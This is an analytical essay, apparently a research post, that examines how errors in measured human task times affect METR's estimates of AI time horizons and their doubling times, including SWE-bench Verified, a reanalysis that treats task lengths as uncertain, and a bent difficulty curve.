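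METR had timed people on most tasks of around two hours, so a 40% error there is less likely. But long tasks also affect the fitted curve, and more than half of the long tasks in the 2025 suite had estimated lengths. The 10 to 15% reduction METR found when it capped all lengths at eight hours would account for less than half of the 40%.

Some evidence of acceleration predates most of this problem. Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period from 2019, and that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). These results depend mainly on models with horizons of less than two hours. I therefore think some acceleration is likely, but its exact size is uncertain, especially for models released since late 2025.

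For those models, a few long tasks can change the result. In another check, METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was almost entirely due to removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR assigned each of these tasks a length of eight hours, so if that figure is wrong, all five lengths are wrong in the same direction.

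Small differences in doubling time matter even over a year. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A year later, it would be 17 hours if it doubled every 207 days and 34 hours if it doubled every 131 days. Cotra was unsure whether the faster trend was real, so she raised her forecast for the end of 2026 from slightly under 20 hours to 24. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100.

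Long-range forecasts are even more sensitive if they assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before. According to Kwa's note, changing how quickly doublings shorten in the AI Futures timelines model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. If recent tasks are overestimated, recent doublings look shorter than they were, and a forecaster could mistake this for the start of such a trend. That mistake would be easy to make, because the four growth curves Moss fitted in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describe the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

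### Why SWE-bench Verified gave 70 days

SWE-bench Verified provides a real example of a timing error that depends on task length. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on that benchmark, using scores from late 2023 through 2024, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suites.

If timing errors alone explain the gap, γ must be about 2. The six issues on which METR timed contractors allow a rough check. Between the shortest band and the one-to-four-hour band, contractors' times rose by a factor of about 4.5, from 33 minutes to about two and a half hours. The listed lengths rose by a factor of 31, from 3.9 minutes to two hours. This gives

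γ = log 31 / log 4.5 ≈ 2.3

At that value, a true doubling time of 143 days would appear to be about 63 days, so the timing error is large enough to explain the whole gap. Weaker models' horizons are underestimated because the easy tasks they can do look shorter than they are. Stronger models' horizons are more accurate, so horizons appear to grow faster than they do.

Six issues cannot establish this. If contractors typically needed 15 minutes for issues in the shortest band, γ would be 1.5 and a doubling time of 143 days would appear as 96 days. The result also depends on using 3.9 minutes for that band. A lower limit of five minutes for the band would give 8.7 minutes instead, and the six issues would then imply an apparent doubling time of about 83 days.

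There are other possible causes. Models may have seen some of the problems in training, as OpenAI later concluded, and newer models had more opportunity to see them. Developers also paid close attention to the benchmark and may have improved the software around their models for it. The long issues that passed OpenAI's quality check are probably easier than typical two-hour tasks, so a model that solves them gets a longer horizon than it should.

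The benchmark may measure skills that improved faster. A doubling time of 70 days is within the range METR found across software, mathematics and science benchmarks. To find out how much of the gap comes from the annotators, METR would need to time contractors on many more issues from each band and refit the trend with those times.

### The reanalysis of 29 November 2026

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, published on 29 November 2026, is the most direct test of how errors in human times affect METR's trend. It treats task lengths as uncertain rather than exact, and carries the uncertainty from failures, rough estimates and small numbers of attempts through to the horizons and doubling times. AI wrote practically all the code, which is public along with its documentation.

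This kind of analysis generally replaces each task length with a range of plausible values. The researcher draws one value for each task from its range, refits the agents' horizons and the trend, and repeats the process many times. The variation between repetitions shows how much the human times contribute to the uncertainty in the final result.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
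| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
| Shift all human times by the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

Uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14% because independent uncertainties combine as squares. Since 1.14² is 1.30, it adds about 30% to the variance. For Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a 14% increase on the logarithmic scale would give about 4.4 to 79 hours. The small increase is consistent with METR's view, in its note on modelling assumptions, that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

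Counting failures has a larger effect, but one similar enough across agents to leave the trend almost unchanged. If the weakest agent's horizon rises by 28% and the strongest agent's by 47%, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.15, or a fifth of a doubling. The horizon doubles more than seven times between GPT-4 (3.6 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), so the doubling time would shorten by less than 3%.

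This is reassuring about leaving out failed attempts, which should in principle shorten the recorded times of long tasks most. The effect may be limited because METR estimated the lengths of so many long tasks instead of measuring them. Including failed attempts can raise a measured time considerably, but it does not automatically change a researcher's estimate.

The factor of 2.3 is best read as a possible error in individual horizons. It applies if METR's typical baseliner is one standard deviation faster or slower than the middle of the intended population, which could happen if METR recruited from an unusual group. Because the error is the same for every task, it cannot change the doubling time. The stability of the doubling time in this case follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about METR's data.

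ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias, stronger baseliners doing the harder tasks, and it could change the doubling time by more than 10%. If γ is 0.84, as in the table of biases, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true doubling time of 110 days.

Testing Cunningham's worry also takes a different kind of evidence. If METR's researchers tend to guess too high on long tasks, drawing random values around their guesses will not reveal the error, because those values will also be centred too high.

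### Difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes

Even if human times were measured perfectly, each doubling of the horizon might not represent the same amount of progress. That depends on how quickly tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer, which Nguyen and Fithian estimated in October 2026.

They gave each AI an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, and modelled the chance of success p as

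log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

The slope β is the same for every AI. A task's difficulty is the sum of a value f that depends on its human time, an effect shared by its task family, and an effect specific to the task. In METR's method, f is linear in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed f to curve, but never to fall as human time increased.

They also allowed for repeated runs by the same AI on the same task tending to have the same result. In 83% of cases, either all of an AI's runs on a task succeeded or all of them failed. If the runs had been independent, as the simpler model assumes, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less evidence than one run on each of eight tasks.

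To check that the curve's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes did not just reflect noise, they repeatedly fitted the curve to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The bent curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two curves nearly coincided, so the flat stretch has little effect on their estimated horizons.

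It does affect where the trend since 2023 starts. METR's old and new horizons for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 are 8.5 and 3.6 minutes. They differ by 1.2 doublings, or more than five months of progress at the TH1.1 rate, but represent almost the same level of ability on the curve. A doubling time measured from a start in this stretch therefore depends partly on a horizon that cannot be determined well from the data.

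The long-run exponential trend does not seem to come from the straight-line assumption. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the AIs' estimated abilities on a suitably rescaled axis, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's method may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures human time. Nguyen and Fithian's model does not use release dates, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

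### Could reading time explain the flat stretch?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are measured well, so any error that varies with task length would bend their curve. Reading time is an obvious possible source of such error, since it took up much of METR's shorter baselines.

A reading time that was the same for every task would make the curve of difficulty against recorded time steeper instead of flatter. Suppose reading adds four minutes to every task. Tasks with 1 and 3 minutes of real work are then recorded as 5 and 7 minutes. The work triples but the recorded time rises by only 40%, so difficulty rises unusually fast with recorded time.

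Reading time that varies between tasks could weaken the relationship between recorded time and difficulty for agents. Suppose two tasks each need three minutes of work, but the instructions take one minute to read for the first and nine for the second. METR records them as 4 and 12 minutes. An agent reads either set of instructions in seconds and may find the tasks equally easy. If there are many such pairs, recorded time will be a poor measure of difficulty.

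This probably explains only part of the flat stretch. A task recorded as two minutes contains at most two minutes of work. Even if a 30-minute task included 11 minutes of reading, which is near the top of the range METR observed for tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, it would still contain 19 minutes of work, more than nine times as much. Many of the longer tasks in this range must therefore be only slightly harder for agents than the shorter ones, perhaps because people spend the extra time looking things up or typing.

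METR could use its screen recordings to test whether the time baseliners spend reading instructions partly explains why the curve is shallow. Reviewers would note when each baseliner finished reading, subtract the reading time from the baseline, and refit the curve. If reading time is part of the cause, the new curve would be steeper.

### The 3.6-month doubling time

In November 2026 the reported doubling time was 3.6 months (about 110 days). In TH1.1, it was 4.3 months (131 days) for the trend since 2023. Newsroom America describes horizons on METR's original plot as doubling every four months. These figures are close enough that a modest timing error on the longest tasks could account for the difference.

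Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale with longer tasks, whose lengths are mostly estimates. The next table shows what a 3.6-month doubling time would become if those estimates were consistently wrong. It assumes that the error starts at zero and grows steadily over either a tenfold or a hundredfold range of true lengths.

| Longest tasks listed at | True doubling time, tenfold range | True doubling time, hundredfold range |
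|---|---|---|
| Half their true length | 2.5 months | 3.1 months |
| Their true length | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 times their true length | 4.2 months | 3.9 months |
| Twice their true length | 4.7 months | 4.1 months |
| Four times their true length | 5.8 months | 4.7 months |

An overestimate of 50% to 100% over a tenfold range would bring the doubling time back to 4.3 months, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether progress sped up between January and November. But even a fourfold overestimate would give 5.8 months, which is shorter than the long-run figure of 6.8. The evidence that horizons have recently grown faster than their 2019–2025 average is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling time of 3.6 months in particular.

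The shape of the difficulty curve adds a separate uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in TH1.1. If it has another flat stretch between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement in ability could raise an agent's horizon from 30 hours to 100, and the horizon would double quickly even if every task length were measured correctly. If the curve becomes steeper instead, horizons will seem to stall while agents continue to improve.

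Other evidence points to faster progress. In a study from the same month, METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. The published version is heavily redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the estimate depends on the same task lengths.

METR could narrow the range in the table without timing people on every long task, because the doubling time depends on the average error, not the error in each task's length. Suppose it obtained one successful baseline for each of ten tasks estimated at 40 hours. Given the errors METR has measured for estimates and baselines, the average of the ten comparisons would have a standard error of about a factor of 1.5. Over a tenfold range, this corresponds to an uncertainty of about 18% in the doubling time. If half of the attempts succeeded, the baselines would take about 800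 hours and cost $80,000 at $100 an hour, before bonuses. METR would still have to account for the failed attempts in its analysis.
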